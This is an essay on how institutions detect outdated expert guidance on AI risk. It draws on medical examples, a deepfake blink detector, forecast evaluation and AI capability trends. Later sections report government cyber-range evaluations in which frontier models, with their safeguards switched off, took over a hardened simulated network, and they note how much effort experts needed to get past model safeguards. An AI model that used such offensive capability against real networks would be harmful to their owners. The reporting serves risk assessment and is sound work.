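# How institutions detect that expert guidance on AI risk has become outdated

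## Expert guidance on AI risk, and what makes it outdated

Expert guidance on AI risk is any judgement, forecast, threshold or recommended practice that specialists in universities, government bodies or AI companies issue for others to act on. Relying institutions are bodies that base decisions on expert guidance they cannot fully check. Examples include a ministry considering a new law, a regulator reviewing a company's risk assessment, and a company board deciding whether to release a model that only the company's safety staff have tested.

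Governments and companies depend on experts in many fields, but expert advice on AI is harder to keep current because the technology changes quickly. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, first appeared in January 2025. An update followed before the end of that year because a yearly edition could not keep pace, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Most such guidance concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so a sentence about them written in January 2025 refers to different systems when someone reads it in October 2026.

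The guidance takes several forms. A probabilistic assessment attaches a likelihood to an outcome, as the UK National Cyber Security Centre did when it judged, with 95–100% confidence, that AI will make cybercrime more effective by 2027. A threshold marks a level at which someone must act. Some laws set thresholds by computing power, while AI companies tend to set them by capability, such as the point at which a model would give "meaningful uplift" to a person trying to make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, argues that nobody can enforce phrases like this consistently because they aren't quantified.

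A recommended practice describes how an organisation should do a piece of work. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act, for example, calls on developers of the most advanced models to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. A risk-management framework combines many practices and thresholds into one procedure that covers which hazards to look for, how to test for them and what to do about the results. AI companies have published such frameworks since 16 developers signed safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul.

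### From evidence to practice

A finding goes through several stages before it changes what anyone does. Jackson and colleagues describe a method for estimating cyber risk that illustrates these stages. The evidence is an AI model's score on a standard set of hacking exercises. Experts judge what that score implies for real attacks by estimating how many attackers there would be, how often each would strike, how likely each step of an attack would be to succeed and how much damage would follow. A simulation draws many random values from these estimates and combines them into a range for the damage in a year. That range, or a threshold derived from it, is the guidance. A legislature or regulator may turn it into a rule, which engineers and managers then apply in their daily work.

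Any of these links can go stale while the others stay fresh.

Evidence about AI risk becomes outdated as AI systems improve. Over 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. Between January and August of that year, the length of software task that the best systems could finish half the time rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours, so test results from January described only the models available then. Evidence can also become outdated because the baseline it relies on no longer applies. To estimate how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities, researchers need to know what attackers achieve without it. Jackson and colleagues expect such data to become increasingly hard to get as AI becomes part of ordinary operations, until experiments with recruited participants may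 be the only source left. The old baseline would then describe conditions that no longer exist, and a new one would be expensive to collect.

Expert judgement is only as current as the evidence behind it. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate on. An opinion given today may therefore still rest on last year's data. Collecting judgements properly also takes time, money and an experienced facilitator, which gives institutions a reason to reuse old ones. Bengio and colleagues add that people get used to each new capability so quickly that they lose their sense of how fast AI as a whole is advancing.

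Publishing causes the next delay. When the January 2025 report came out, reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were new, and their implications were uncertain. By the time of the update, developers were training all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. A minister who read the January edition that autumn would have found an account that was accurate the previous winter but was now out of date.

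Rules become outdated in a more complicated way, because they mix facts with choices. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. No discovery about AI can make the figure of 50 deaths outdated, because it reflects what legislators decided to care about. New evidence can, however, overturn a developer's assessment that its model does not pose such a risk. The EU Code's phrase "state of the art" does not become outdated, because it refers to whatever methods are best at the time. But Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those methods are, so nobody can say with confidence whether a company has complied. Compliance with a number can at least be checked, even though the number can become outdated.

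Finally, practice can lag behind the rules or get ahead of the evidence. Staff may follow an old checklist for years after the rule behind it has changed. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards to prevent them from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies could neither prove at the time that the models were dangerous nor rule it out.

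An institution that checks only one link can therefore be falsely reassured. For example, a safety manual dated this month may rely on a test that stopped being informative a year ago.

### A definition

Guidance is outdated if it was sound when experts issued it, but applying the same standards to today's evidence would change it in a way that matters for decisions.

Guidance is "sound" here if the evidence available at the time supported it by the standards of the field, even if it was false. Experts can reason well from the best data available and still reach a false conclusion. If better data later reveal the error, the guidance counts as outdated. This definition suits institutions that rely on expert guidance and cannot check directly whether it is true, though it may seem too lenient to the experts. Such institutions can reasonably ask experts to claim no more than the evidence allows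 and to change their advice when the evidence changes.

The phrase "same standards" excludes changes of preference. If a government decides to tolerate less risk than before, it will want stricter thresholds, but the old ones are not outdated in this sense because the change did not come from anything about AI.

The last part of the definition excludes trivial changes. Between December 2024 and the 2025 update, the best models went from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions. That makes a sentence in a report obsolete, but it probably wouldn't change what any ministry does. By contrast, when OpenAI could not rule out that a model would help someone build a biological weapon, it released the model under stricter precautions. Guidance that assumed this risk could be ruled out would have needed revision that day.

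Expert guidance was sound when issued if it followed from applying the field's standards to the evidence available at the time. Guidance is outdated if it was sound when experts issued it, but applying the same standards to today's evidence would produce guidance different enough to change a decision.

Three other failures look much the same from outside, since in each of them an institution followed advice and things went wrong.

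Guidance is mistaken when issued if *g* did not equal *S(E₀)*, meaning that the evidence available at the time did not support it. This test does not depend on later evidence, so a reviewer with all the evidence available in the year of publication could have found the mistake that year.

Sound guidance can also fail because someone uses it outside its stated conditions. Jackson and colleagues describe a persistent temptation to do this with benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Benchmarks can indicate whether a model has a capability, but they do not measure how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow, because these depend on attackers, targets and defences. An official who takes a high score to mean high risk, or a low score to mean safety, has misused a result that may be correct.

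The remaining possibility is that the forecaster gave the right probability based on the evidence, but the less likely outcome happened.

### Advice that was mistaken from the start

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that infants at high risk of allergy should not eat dairy products until age one, eggs until two, or peanuts until three. British guidelines had given similar advice in 1998. Clinics passed the advice on to parents, who had no means of checking it.

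The evidence behind the advice to delay allergenic foods was thin. *What are the beliefs of pediatricians and dietitians regarding complementary food introduction* compares the Academy's statements of 2000 and 2008 and marks the delays "no evidence presented". *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* describes early advice to delay peanuts as expert opinion only, which is slightly too harsh. A nutrition handbook that Skyscape distributes traces the Academy's approach partly to studies in which infants who drank hypoallergenic formula and started allergenic foods late had less eczema than infants on unrestricted diets. But the two groups differed in both formula and first foods, and the benefit was less eczema, so nobody could tell from these results whether a child who eats peanuts late is less likely to become allergic to them.

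The Academy withdrew the advice in 2008. Its new report, *Effects of early nutritional interventions on the development of atopic disease*, described the old recommendations as provisional and found little evidence that waiting beyond four to six months of age prevents allergic disease.

A direct test followed when Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015) published the results of the LEAP trial (Learning Early about Peanut Allergy) in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*. The trial grew out of an earlier finding that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in the United Kingdom as among Israeli children of similar ancestry. British infants typically ate no peanut in their first year, while Israeli infants usually began at about seven months. This suggested that early exposure might protect children, but the two countries differ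 in other ways, and only an experiment could isolate the effect of diet.

The researchers enrolled 640 infants between four and eleven months old, all with severe eczema, egg allergy or both. They first pricked each child's skin with peanut extract, measured the swelling, and excluded children with a swelling of more than 4 mm, who were probably already allergic. They divided the rest into those with no reaction and those with a small one, then randomly assigned the children in each group to eat peanut or avoid it until the age of five. Those assigned to eat peanut had at least 6 g of peanut protein a week, mostly in a puffed maize snack. At five, nearly all the children ate a measured dose of peanut under supervision, the strictest test for a food allergy.

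| Skin test at the start | Children assessed | Allergic at five, after avoiding peanut | Allergic at five, after eating peanut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 530 | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Small reaction (1–4 mm) | 98 | 35.3% | 10.6% |

With both groups combined, *Prevention of Food Allergy* reports allergy in 17.2% of the infants who avoided the food and 3.2% of those who ate it regularly. For infants like these, the avoidance that doctors had recommended was associated with roughly five times as much allergy as regular eating.

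The trial has limits. Parents knew which group their child was in, although the supervised test at the end left little room for biased reporting. The group with a small reaction had only 98 children, so the size of its effect is uncertain. The trial also defined "high risk" as having severe eczema or egg allergy, whereas the Academy's 2008 report applied the term to any infant with an allergic parent or sibling. The result therefore contradicts the old advice for a narrower group of infants than the advice covered.

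The advice was mistaken when issued, rather than outdated, because the evidence available in 2000 did not support such a specific timetable. There is no reason to think that infants' response to peanut changed between 2000 and 2015, so the advice was presumably as wrong in the first year as in the last. That alone does not make it mistaken when issued under the definition above, because well-supported advice can be false. A defender could say that doctors had to tell parents something, that the eczema studies pointed towards delay, and that honest experts give provisional advice when they are unsure. Those reasons would justify a statement that delay might help, but not a timetable with separate ages for milk, eggs and peanuts, for which the Academy had no trial and no direct observation.

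The Academy's 2008 report held that there were not enough data to show a protective effect from any dietary step after four to six months. This was correct at the time. The report became outdated in February 2015, when the trial provided new evidence that, judged by the same standards, changed what doctors should tell parents. Medical bodies issued new guidelines in 2015 and 2017. The Academy replaced its report in 2019 with *The Effects of Early Nutritional Interventions on the Development of Atopic Disease* (Greer, Sicherer and Burks, 2019), in which it accepted that introducing peanut early may prevent peanut allergy.

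Researchers at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported in October 2025 that the share of children with a diagnosed peanut allergy in a network of US practices fell from 0.79% before the new guidelines to 0.45% after they were extended. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the change is in the direction expected from the trial.

### A finding with a limited life

Early in 2018 a program called DeepFake became available that could replace one person's face in a video with another's. Li, Chang and Lyu (2018), in *In Ictu Oculi*, noticed that the faces it produced hardly ever blinked. They explained that the program learned faces from photographs, and few people post photographs of themselves with their eyes shut. They estimated that a photograph would catch a person mid-blink about 7.5% of the time, and the share among published pictures is much lower. An adult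 at rest blinks about 17 times a minute, so half a minute of genuine video should contain eight or nine blinks, and a face with none looks suspicious.

To build a detector from this, Li and colleagues trained a neural network to decide whether an eye was open or closed in each frame, using the preceding frames as context. They trained it on 40 short videos of real people and tested it on ten more. It scored 0.99 at telling open eyes from closed ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while an older method that measures the shape of the eye scored 0.79. The researchers also made 49 fake videos to test whether the detector could tell fake from real, which is what matters to a user. They reported promising results but gave no error rate.

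The cue had a convincing mechanism and a small test behind it, and it was sound as a claim about the fakes of early 2018. The researchers who proposed it warned that a skilled forger could add realistic blinks by editing the video afterwards, using a better model or training on more pictures, and they planned to look for other bodily signals.

That warning separates this case from the peanut advice. Forgers can read the paper and learn which flaw to repair, whereas an infant's immune system does not respond to what doctors publish. Advice to look for missing blinks becomes outdated once common tools produce faces that blink normally. After that it does harm, because a viewer who sees a blink will take it as a sign that the video is real. The 2018 test cannot show whether common tools have reached that point. Its 49 videos all came from one program, and the result is no guide to a video from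 2026 until somebody repeats the test on current fakes.

The same cue shows how easily people could misuse guidance that is still sound. Li and colleagues remark that people blink less while reading, and that many politicians on film are probably reading. A fact-checker who called a six-second clip of a minister at a lectern fake because the minister did not blink would be applying the rule where its basis is weakest. That would be the fact-checker's error, and a better detector would not fix it.

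### An event with a 30% chance

Suppose an adviser tells a government that there is a 30% chance of a serious AI-enabled attack on a hospital network within a year. The government decides against an expensive protection programme, and eight months later the attack happens. A parliamentary committee then asks why anyone still listens to the adviser.

This evidence alone does not support the committee's case against the adviser. If her probabilities are exactly right, events she gives a 30% chance will happen about three times in ten. If the attack happening were enough to discredit her, her only safe forecast would have been 100%, which would have been wrong given what anyone knew at the time.

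The event does carry some information, and Bayes' rule says how much. The odds between two advisers after the event equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

(trust in A : trust in B) after = (trust in A : trust in B) before × (A's probability ÷ B's probability)

Suppose the government trusted two advisers equally, and the first had put the chance of an attack at 30% and the second at 60%. After the attack, the odds favour the second adviser by two to one, and trust in the first falls from a half to a third. That is a real loss but far from a refutation of her forecast. If the second adviser had said 5%, the attack would instead favour the first by six to one. A committee can therefore tell whether the attack should raise or lower its trust in an adviser only by comparing her forecast with the alternatives.

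A single event can be strong evidence against an extreme forecast. If an expert gives an attack a 1% chance and it happens, that counts against her by thirty to one compared with someone who said 30%. A larger number of forecasts also makes errors easier to detect. If she makes ten good forecasts of 30% about independent events, the probability that seven or more of the events happen is about 1%, so a committee that saw this result could fairly conclude that something was wrong. But ten forecasts that all rest on one assumption about the speed of AI progress can fail together, and then they are closer to one bad forecast than to ten.

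The inquiry should also ask two questions that have little to do with the adviser's skill. The first is whether the government treated 30% as if it meant "no". A 30% chance of a closed hospital may well justify the programme of protection, in which case the government made a poor decision from a sound forecast. The second is what to expect next year. The attack is new evidence about what attackers can do, and it may push a sensible estimate well above 30%. The old figure would then be outdated for the coming year, even though it was reasonable for the past one.

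### Matching the check to the failure

Institutions need more than one kind of check to catch these failures, because the evidence of each appears in a different place.

To find out whether guidance was mistaken when issued, someone has to go back to the original file and check what supported each recommendation. It helps if that person did not write the guidance. For the peanut advice, this check would have been quick. A search for new studies can also expose the error, but only after those studies have been done, and the decisive peanut trial began enrolling infants six years after the Academy's statement.

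An institution can't detect outdated guidance by rereading the file, because the reasoning was sound when it was written. When knowledge has advanced, as it did between 2008 and 2015, the institution needs regular searches of the research literature. When the world has changed, the literature may not report the change, so somebody must repeat the measurement. A government that relied on the blinking cue would have to test it periodically on new fakes, or watch for the developments that the researchers who proposed it had predicted would defeat it.

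A reviewer can find misuse of guidance by comparing the cases in which people applied it with the conditions set out in it. The peanut trial, for example, excluded infants with large skin reactions, and Du Toit and colleagues state that the safety of early peanut is unknown for these infants. A clinic that fed such infants peanut without precautions would be going beyond the evidence, and new research on other children would not reveal the misuse.

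An institution cannot tell bad luck from poor judgement in a single case. It needs a record of many forecasts, each with a probability and a date, and it has to wait for the outcomes. Without that record, the committee in the hospital case has only one bad outcome to go on. It may dismiss a good forecaster because of that outcome, or keep a bad one who has been lucky so far.

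## How long expert guidance stays valid

How often an institution needs to recheck its guidance depends on how quickly that kind of guidance becomes outdated after it is issued. This period is the guidance's shelf life. Researchers have measured it in medicine, where the advice and the trials that overturn it both have known dates.

### Shelf life in medicine

Much medical advice rests on systematic reviews, which gather the studies on one question and combine their results. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) examined 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005, each about a particular drug, device or procedure, and looked for later evidence that should have prompted an update. It used a method from studies of patients, in which a review "survived" until the first such evidence appeared. The median survival was the age by which half of the reviews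 needed an update.

How long guidance stays valid depends on what counts as a failure. *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (2007) set out two kinds of signal, one of them numerical. For that kind, the researchers added the new trials to the old calculation and checked whether the result had gained or lost statistical significance, or whether the effect size had changed by at least half. A review that had found a 30% reduction in deaths would fail if the new trials brought the figure down to 10%. A result that moved from just inside the usual limit of significance to just outside it did not count as a signal.

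A review could also become outdated because experts had begun to describe the treatment differently. The researchers placed each conclusion on a five-point scale from "definitely effective" through "uncertain" to "definitely ineffective". If a major new trial, a newer review, a clinical guideline or a textbook moved a conclusion one step along the scale, they recorded a major change. A two-step move could invalidate the old review. Serious new evidence of harm also counted, as did a clearly better treatment.

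Signals that a review was out of date appeared for 57 of the 100, and the median survival was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6). Within two years of publication, 23 reviews had gone out of date, 15 of them within the first year, and seven were already out of date when published. Reviews of heart and circulation treatments went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

Seven reviews had already failed at publication, probably because reviewers typically stop searching for trials more than a year before a review reaches its readers. Only 4% of the reviews had a signal within a year of the last search, against 15% within a year of publication. Strictly speaking, those seven reviews were mistaken when issued rather than outdated, even if the reviewers had reasoned correctly from the trials they had collected.

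A signal also doesn't always mean that guidance is outdated. Doctors may well keep prescribing a drug after new trials halve its estimated benefit, and Shojania's team judged the signals without help from specialists in each topic. So the advice may have stayed usable for longer than 5.5 years.

The figure is similar for clinical guidelines, which tell doctors what to do. In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), Shekelle and colleagues checked 17 guidelines from a US government agency by searching the literature and asking the experts who had written them. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the team could not reach a conclusion on the last. About half were outdated after 5.8 years. Validity varied greatly by subject. *Current Validity of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002) recommended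 withdrawing the guidelines on heart failure and unstable angina but keeping those on pressure ulcers and cardiac rehabilitation unchanged.

Shekelle's team advised checking guidelines every three years, and many guideline programmes still follow a similar rule. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* traces the figure to the team's estimate that one guideline in ten was outdated by 3.6 years. The team used the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval, 2.6 years. The rule therefore reflects a choice to tolerate roughly one outdated guideline in ten, and an institution with more at stake could reasonably choose a shorter interval from the same data.

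Individual recommendations stay valid longer than the guidelines that contain them. In a sample of 113 recommendations from four guidelines of the Spanish health service, 92% were still valid one year after the original literature search, 86% after two years, 81% after three and 78% after four. Whole guidelines can still become outdated sooner, because one outdated recommendation can be enough to require a revision. If a guideline contained ten recommendations, each with an independent 92% chance of staying valid for a year, there would be a 57% chance that at least one became outdated in that time. The Spanish figures are less certain than they appear, however, because the clinicians and methodologists who assessed the new studies often disagreed about which ones were important enough to require a change.

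All of these figures come from ordinary medicine, where large trials take years. COVID-19 is a better guide to a fast-moving field. During the pandemic NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, searched for new evidence every week and revised its recommendations one at a time. *Lifespan of COVID-19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 of them and found a median life of 739 days, compared with about five years for NICE's guidelines in general. Recommendations about drugs lasted 335 days, while those about other treatments, such as breathing support and rehabilitation, lasted 775. The study also counted small edits and the withdrawal of whole guidelines as endings, so some recommendations ended for reasons unrelated to new evidence.

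McFarlane's team also found that recommendations based on numerical evidence lasted 321 days, while those based only on the committee's consensus lasted 739. A recommendation can survive for years because nobody runs the study that would overturn it, as happened with the old advice to keep peanuts away from infants. The longer survival of consensus recommendations therefore doesn't show that consensus is the better foundation.

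### What a review interval costs

A shelf life becomes useful to a relying institution once it can work out how much of the time its guidance will be outdated under a given review schedule. Suppose that valid guidance fails at a constant rate λ per year, and that every T years someone checks it, notices any failure and corrects it at once. If the guidance is valid just after a check, the chance that it is still valid t years later is e^(−λt), so the chance that it is outdated is 1 − e^(−λt). That chance starts at zero and is highest just before the next check. Its average over the whole interval is the share of time for which the guidance is outdated:

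share outdated = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

Half of the guidance is still valid after the median life m, so e^(−λm) = ½ and λ = 0.693/m. For the systematic reviews, m = 5.5 years, so λ is about 0.126 per year. With a check every five years, λT = 0.630 and e^(−λT) = 0.533, so the share outdated is 1 − 0.467/0.630, or about 26%.

| Time between checks | Share of time outdated, median life 5.5 years | Share of time outdated, median life 1 year |
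|---|---|---|
| Five years | 26% | 72% |
| One year | 6% | 28% |
| Three months | 2% | 8% |

The one-year median is illustrative and was not measured in AI, but it is possible, since the COVID-19 drug recommendations lasted slightly less. If guidance had a median life of one year, an annual report would be outdated more than a quarter of the time on average, and a reader who opened it just before the next edition would have a 50% chance of finding it outdated.

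When checks are frequent relative to how long guidance stays valid, the formula reduces to roughly λT/2. Halving the interval then halves the time spent with outdated guidance but doubles the number of checks. Few institutions check nearly that often. *Updated recommendations* found a median of 7.2 years between versions among nine updated NICE guidelines. Guidance with a median life of 5.5 years would be outdated for about a third of the time if it were corrected only every 7.2 years.

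The formula is optimistic because it assumes that guidance is corrected as soon as a check finds it outdated. NICE took 29 days on average to publish a COVID-19 update, which is very quick, but even that delay matters when guidance becomes outdated quickly. If guidance stays valid for a median of one year and is checked every three months, a 29-day delay raises the share of time it is outdated from 8% to about 12 or 13%. Checks that miss some outdated guidance would raise it further.

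The evidence for assuming a constant failure rate is mixed. The assumption fits the systematic reviews fairly well. With a median of 5.5 years, it implies that 12% should fail within one year and 22% within two, and 15% and 23% did. It does not fit the American guidelines, which had a median of 5.8 years. At a constant rate, a tenth of them should have failed within 11 months, but Shekelle's team estimated that this took 3.6 years, so these guidelines seem to have lasted well at first and then failed quickly. Among the Spanish recommendations, the failure rate fell from 8% of the valid ones in the first year to about 4% in the fourth. The samples are too small to establish either pattern. An institution that expects early failures should first check its guidance soon after publication, but it could safely wait a while if it expects failures to come late.

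### How fast AI capabilities grow

The nearest measurements for AI track how fast the systems improve, not how long advice about them stays valid. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

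These numbers depend on the choice of tasks. METR's previous set of tasks gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024. The numbers depend less on the estimates of how long people take, which were another obvious weakness because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, varied the treatment of those human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

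The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, measures the same kind of trend for hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI writes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend. A separate study by Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

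The difference between a doubling time of eight months and one of 4.7 months compounds. Over one year, the tasks become 2.8 times as long at the slower rate and almost six times as long at the faster one. Over two years, the factors are 8 and 34. If a ministry had planned on the November figure, its estimate of task length would have been well below the actual length by the following autumn.

The later estimate is consistent with the November figure, because AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presented eight months as an estimated upper bound on the doubling time, which allowed for faster progress. But a busy official would probably have used eight months as a best guess, and that reading became outdated within three months.

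Development inside AI companies may also be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR's estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, but outsiders cannot verify much of this because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. If guidance also became outdated at twice the rate, guidance that previously had a median life of one year and was checked annually would be outdated 46% of the time instead of 28%. An institution that set its review schedule before the acceleration could not detect this change from the schedule alone.

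### Whether guidance on AI expires in months

In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", as Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reported. The agencies' claim was about assumptions, and it would take several further premises to conclude that guidance expires in months because capabilities double in months.

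Using AI's doubling time to judge how long guidance stays valid assumes that doublings on test tasks correspond to similar growth in what AI can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes this. It compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI, and finds that the length of real tasks that models complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. The data cover only one company over a few months, but they come from real work, which is messier than anything a computer can mark automatically. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model's jump from three minutes to thirty is therefore a much smaller achievement than a jump from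 thirty minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Because equal numbers of doublings can represent different amounts of progress, a doubling time can't show how long guidance stays valid without some further check on what each doubling involved.

Even when capability has clearly grown, as in AISI's December 2026 test, risk does not necessarily grow at the same rate, because harm also depends on attackers, targets and defences. For the test, AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

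That is a striking gain in capability, but AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. A criminal using the public version of the model against a company with a competent security team would also have to get past its safeguards and the company's defenders. Safeguards also change over time. AISI's trends report describes a 40-fold difference in the effort experts needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart, although AISI's testers found weaknesses in every system they tried.

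The risk could still be as large as the test results suggest, or larger. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". The simulated network may also have been better protected than many real ones. Risk can grow faster than capability if a new model becomes capable enough to defeat a common defence. An institution can't tell from the doubling time alone which of these is happening.

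The argument's weakest premise is its last, that a change in risk changes the guidance. How long guidance lasts depends on how much progress it allows for. Suppose a recommendation holds until models can complete tasks k times as long as today's. If that length doubles every D months, the recommendation lasts D × log₂ k months, which equals one doubling time only when k is 2. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a recommendation that fails when tasks become one and a half times as long lasts less than three months. One that can withstand an eightfold increase lasts 14 months, or two years if the doubling time is eight months.

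Guidance about what AI models cannot do stays accurate until a model reaches the stated limit, then fails all at once rather than at a constant rate. For example, the statement that no tested model could take over a well-protected network without a planted route was accurate for GPT-5.6 Sol but false for GPT-6 Astra. Someone relying on that statement needed to know how close the next model was to the limit, and the average time such guidance stays valid would have been little help.

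Some advice stays valid even when the assessment of the threat changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the protective steps that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published after the Zero Energy test. He advised organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, use passkeys, keep tested backups, watch for suspicious activity and retire old systems that nobody can patch. Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new. The assessment of what attackers could do had changed a great deal since April, but the steps had not, because they also work against human intruders and become more valuable as attackers improve.

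He does set one time limit in his list, saying that organisations should deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". A company that had adopted the same steps years earlier, but allowed itself a week for repairs, would need to change that limit and could keep nearly everything else, so a single review date would not suit the whole policy. Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) warned in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* that a fixed date can waste effort in a slow-moving field and come too late in a fast-moving one. One page of security advice can contain both slow-changing and fast-changing material.

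## Scheduled reviews and the surveillance of new evidence

From the mid-1950s until 1988, many books on infant care told parents to lay babies on their fronts to sleep. Babies who sleep that way are more likely to die suddenly and without explanation. By 1970 researchers had published enough data to show this, but nobody combined the data for another 18 years. Two routines might have exposed the error sooner. One is scheduled review, in which an institution reopens its guidance after a fixed time. The other is evidence surveillance, a regular but limited search for new findings that could overturn the guidance.

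### The advice to lay infants on their fronts

*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) traced advice on sleeping position through 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. The reviewer who classified the texts did not see their dates.

In the 1940s almost every text favoured putting babies to sleep on the back or the side. Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, reported in 1944 that most babies who had apparently suffocated lay face down (68%, according to The Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position*, 2026). A health campaign against front sleeping followed, but it did not last. In 1945 the paediatrician Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under a rubber sheet. He rejected the suffocation theory and also objected that it made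 parents feel guilty.

Advice on infant sleeping position changed in the mid-1950s. Benjamin Spock recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care* and on their fronts in the 1956 edition. He later explained that a baby on its back might choke on vomit and would tend to flatten one side of its head, and many other authors repeated this. Through the 1960s and 1970s, a substantial share of books favoured the front and others the side or back, so the advice a family got depended on the book it bought. The last text in favour of the front appeared in 1988. In the early 1990s most texts recommended the side or told parents to avoid the front, and they did not consistently recommend the back, which is the safest position, until 1995.

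Nobody had tested the choking argument before authors adopted it, so in the terms used above, the advice was mistaken when issued, like the advice to keep peanuts from infants. The choking case is still a good test of surveillance because the evidence against the advice arrived while parents were following it.

By 1970, two case-control studies had compared the sleeping positions of babies who died with those of living babies from the same area. One covered 107 deaths in London and the other 139 in Northern Ireland. Gilbert and colleagues pooled the two and found that the odds of sleeping on the front rather than the back were about three times as high among the babies who died (odds ratio 2.93, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). The interval excludes 1, the value that would mean no difference between the two groups.

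To estimate how many deaths the delay caused, the researchers took the rate of sudden infant death in England and Wales in the year after the government's 1991 "Back to Sleep" campaign, 0.6 per 1,000 births. They assumed that the rate would have been that low from 1974 onwards if parents had never received the harmful advice. The difference comes to 11,000 deaths by 1991, or nearly 12 a week. They estimated 50,000 or more deaths across the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia.

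They describe the British figure as crude, and it is probably too high, because it includes the effect of anything else that made infants safer in those years. But the rate fell by 50–70% in many countries as front sleeping became rarer, and it is hard to think of another cause that would have affected all of them at the same time.

### Recomputing the result after each study

An ordinary meta-analysis pools all the studies on a question once. A cumulative meta-analysis adds them in order of publication and recomputes the pooled result after each addition, so readers can see when the answer became clear.

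Let yᵢ be the logarithm of the odds ratio in study i, and vᵢ its variance, which is smaller for larger studies. Let τ² measure how much the true effect differs from one study to another. Each study gets a weight, and the pooled result is the weighted average of the studies so far:

wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

pooled result = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with standard error 1 / √(Σ wᵢ)

Every new study adds a term to each sum, so the standard error tends to shrink. A reviewer who kept this running total would have made the first entry in 1965 and the second in 1970. On the logarithmic scale, the 1970 result is 1.08 with a standard error of 0.48, which is 2.25 standard errors from no effect and past the usual limit of 1.96.

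A ministry in 1970 would have had reasons to hesitate. In the London study, coroners recorded the position in which each dead baby lay, while health visitors recorded the usual position of the living ones. Because babies can roll over, the two records were not directly comparable. Froggatt, who ran the Northern Irish study, doubted his own finding because it held for the babies' usual position but not for the position in which parents found them. Still, the case for front sleeping rested on no comparative data. Anyone who thought the two studies too weak to act on should have given even less weight to the untested theory that babies on their backs might choke on vomit.

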